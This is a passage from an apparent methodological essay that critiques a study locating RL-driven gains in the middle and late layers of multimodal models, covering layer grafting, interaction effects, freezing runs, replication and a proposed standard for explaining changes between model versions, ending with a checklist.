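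In ReVisual-R1, the only recipe with a plausible gain in reasoning, grafting the middle and late layers recovered 4 of the 7 points, but grafting the early layers alone also recovered 4. The alignment results fit the claim better in two recipes. In OpenMMReasoner, the middle and late layers recovered 4 of 6 points and the early layers recovered 2. In ReVisual-R1, the middle and late layers recovered all 3 points and the early layers recovered none. In MMR1, however, the early layers recovered 10 points, while the middle and late layers recovered 5 of 8.

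### Test the interaction

If the block's effect depends heavily on which version of the other layers surrounds it, the researcher should stop assigning the block a share of the gain. The claim then has to state which version of the other layers the effect was measured with.

Li and colleagues don't calculate interactions, but they ran every combination, so anyone can calculate them from their table. For alignment, the interaction between the early layers and the other two blocks is 0 in OpenMMReasoner, −7 in MMR1 and 0 in ReVisual-R1. For reasoning, it is 2, −18 and −1 in the same order. MMR1's trained early layers add 19 points to reasoning when the other layers come from the supervised model, but only 1 when they come from the RL model.

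A complete set of combinations also allows a steadier estimate of what each block does. For each block, one can average the four scores with its trained version and subtract the average of the four without it:

$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{trained}} \text{score} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{not trained}} \text{score}$$

These are the results, averaged over the three recipes:

| Block from the RL model | Average effect on alignment | Average effect on reasoning |
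|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Middle | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Late | +0.4 | +0.4 |

With 100 independent items per test, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of the effects is clearly different from zero. The middle layers have the largest estimated effect on alignment, as expected if the claim is true. There is no evidence here that the changes to the late layers matter much for either score.

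### Add freezing runs only if the claim is about learning

Training runs with frozen layers are worth doing only if someone claims that training has to change certain layers. That claim should be dropped if the model still achieves the gain with those layers frozen.

Li and colleagues did make such a claim, and tested it on OpenMMReasoner by freezing one third of the layers at a time:

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
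|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, all layers free | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

The last three columns are public tests of mathematics with images. Li and colleagues write that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements in both fine-grained and benchmark metrics". But with those layers frozen, reasoning still rose from 26 to 34, as in full training, and alignment rose by 6 points instead of 8. On MathVista the model gained 1.4 points instead of 1.6. Full training lowered the MathVision score, so freezing had no gain to remove there.

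The results for the middle layers don't fit the claim much better. With these layers frozen, the model kept the whole gain in alignment, and its reasoning score of 38 was the highest in the table. However, it lost the small gain on MathVista, and its vision score fell to 25. On MathVerse, all three frozen runs scored below the supervised model, and the run with frozen early layers scored lowest.

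Even a clear result for each block wouldn't have tested the claim as stated, because the middle and late layers may compensate for each other. Testing it would require a run with both frozen, and the experiments didn't include one.

The comparison also has problems. The supervised OpenMMReasoner model scores 78 on reasoning in the table of hybrids but 26 in this one, and its alignment score drops from 55 to 21. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the two sets of results may not measure the same thing. They also used smaller batches and shorter answers for the frozen runs, and it isn't clear whether they retrained the unfrozen model with those settings. If the unfrozen model is the public one, the runs differ in more than which layers were frozen.

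### Repeat the result on new items and seeds

A claim that has passed the earlier checks should still go no further if the effect disappears on new test items or in new training runs. New items are enough to recheck a hybrid, but a claim about what training usually does also needs new runs. Li and colleagues report one score per condition, without confidence intervals or repeated freezing runs. Their three recipes provide some replication, but all the models belong to the Qwen family, a limitation they acknowledge.

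Ji and colleagues give an example of fuller reporting. They compared moving a complete reinforcement-learning update between models with moving only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, scaled up to the same size. On the 1,000 questions of MathVista, the complete update gave 767 correct answers and the strongest directions alone gave 810. They report the 4.3-point difference with a paired 95% interval from 2.1 to 6.5.

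They then repeated the comparison with updates from three training seeds, which gave an average advantage of 4.1 points. Ten runs with random directions of the same size averaged 74.05%, compared with 81.00% for the strongest directions. They also list the three of 15 comparisons in which their method did worse. These details help a reader judge how far to trust the numbers, but they don't locate a capability, because the experiments changed matrices in every layer.

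Li and colleagues posted their preprint on 12 February 2026, and no later version or published reply appears to change its results. Ji and colleagues cite the study as related work, but their experiments address a different question.

### What the study does support

Some of the findings are better supported than the conclusion. The increase in attention to the image was consistent across recipes, which makes it a good candidate for a patching experiment. Alignment also rose in every recipe, while vision fell in two of the three. This fits the argument that a higher benchmark score doesn't show that a model's vision has improved.

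The freezing runs also give some support to the narrower claim that reinforcement learning doesn't need to change the early layers. With those layers frozen, the model matched or beat full training on everything except MathVerse. The hybrids show that one can combine layers from these models without ruining performance, but the scores don't show which layers produce the gain.

A fair conclusion is that changes to the middle layers may contribute to alignment in two of the three recipes, but the evidence doesn't show that refining the middle and late layers is necessary.

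### A proposed reporting standard

Part of the problem is that the abstract combines descriptive measurements and interventions in one conclusion. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose a standard for keeping them apart. They want developers to explain the change between two versions of a model, and they list ten requirements in four groups:

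| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both models in the same way; name the layers or other parts involved; show that the internal difference goes with the change in behaviour |
| Validity | Check that the result survives rewording and retraining; compare it with the effect of unrelated training |
| Actionability | Test the explanation by intervening; identify something that developers can adjust |
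| Monitoring | Find when the change first appeared during training; link each claim to its data and settings; state clearly which claims are correlational and which are causal |

They also fill in a sample report for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of 93 emergencies, and the fine-tuned one in 10.8%. A placebo model, trained with the same settings on correct advice, recommended it in 36.6%, which wasn't significantly different from the original model's rate.

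The sample report uses CKA to find that the two models differ most at the third-to-last layer, and labels that evidence "Correlational". It lists the patching results under a separate heading for causal evidence. Copying the original model's state at that layer into the fine-tuned model raised the rate to 22.6%, which closed about 65% of the gap. The same patch at an early layer didn't significantly restore the rate, and patching the placebo model didn't significantly raise its rate. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate to 10.8%.

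The placebo model, which was trained on creative writing, is the most useful addition to the tests described so far. In another experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency. The original Llama model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the harmful model's recommendations hardly changed. The placebo model's recommendations didn't change significantly either, so the loss of sensitivity wasn't specific to the medical training.

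The sample report still claims too much about location. The patch replaces the whole residual stream, so it doesn't show that the useful change is in the third-to-last layer. Ciaperoni and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they note that a patch at the final layer trivially reproduces the other model's output.

The researchers also changed how they chose layers as they went. In three larger models, CKA selected the last layer, so they switched to a version that rescales every coordinate. For one model, they then rejected the layer this version selected because patching there produced broken text. These changes may be sensible, but researchers should report their selection rule and every layer they tried. They should also state whether they exchanged weights or activations, since "causal" can refer to either.

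Under this standard, the attention patterns and weight changes in Li and colleagues' study would count as correlational evidence, and the hybrids and freezing runs as causal tests. However, the unexplained scores of 78 and 26 would raise doubts about whether the study meets the first requirement, and the missing item counts would make its claims hard to trace.

### A short checklist

- Which of the four questions does the claim answer, and what result would refute it?
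- How many test items are there, and is the gain clearly larger than its error?
- Do the weights of the named layers differ between the two models at all?
- Does reverting those layers remove the gain, and does grafting them produce it?
- Do equally large sets of other layers do worse?
- Is the effect similar whichever model the surrounding layers come from?
- If the claim is about learning, does the gain disappear when all the named layers are frozen together?
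- Does the result hold on new items, with new seeds and against placebo training?
- Do the sentences in the abstract agree with the numbers in the tables?
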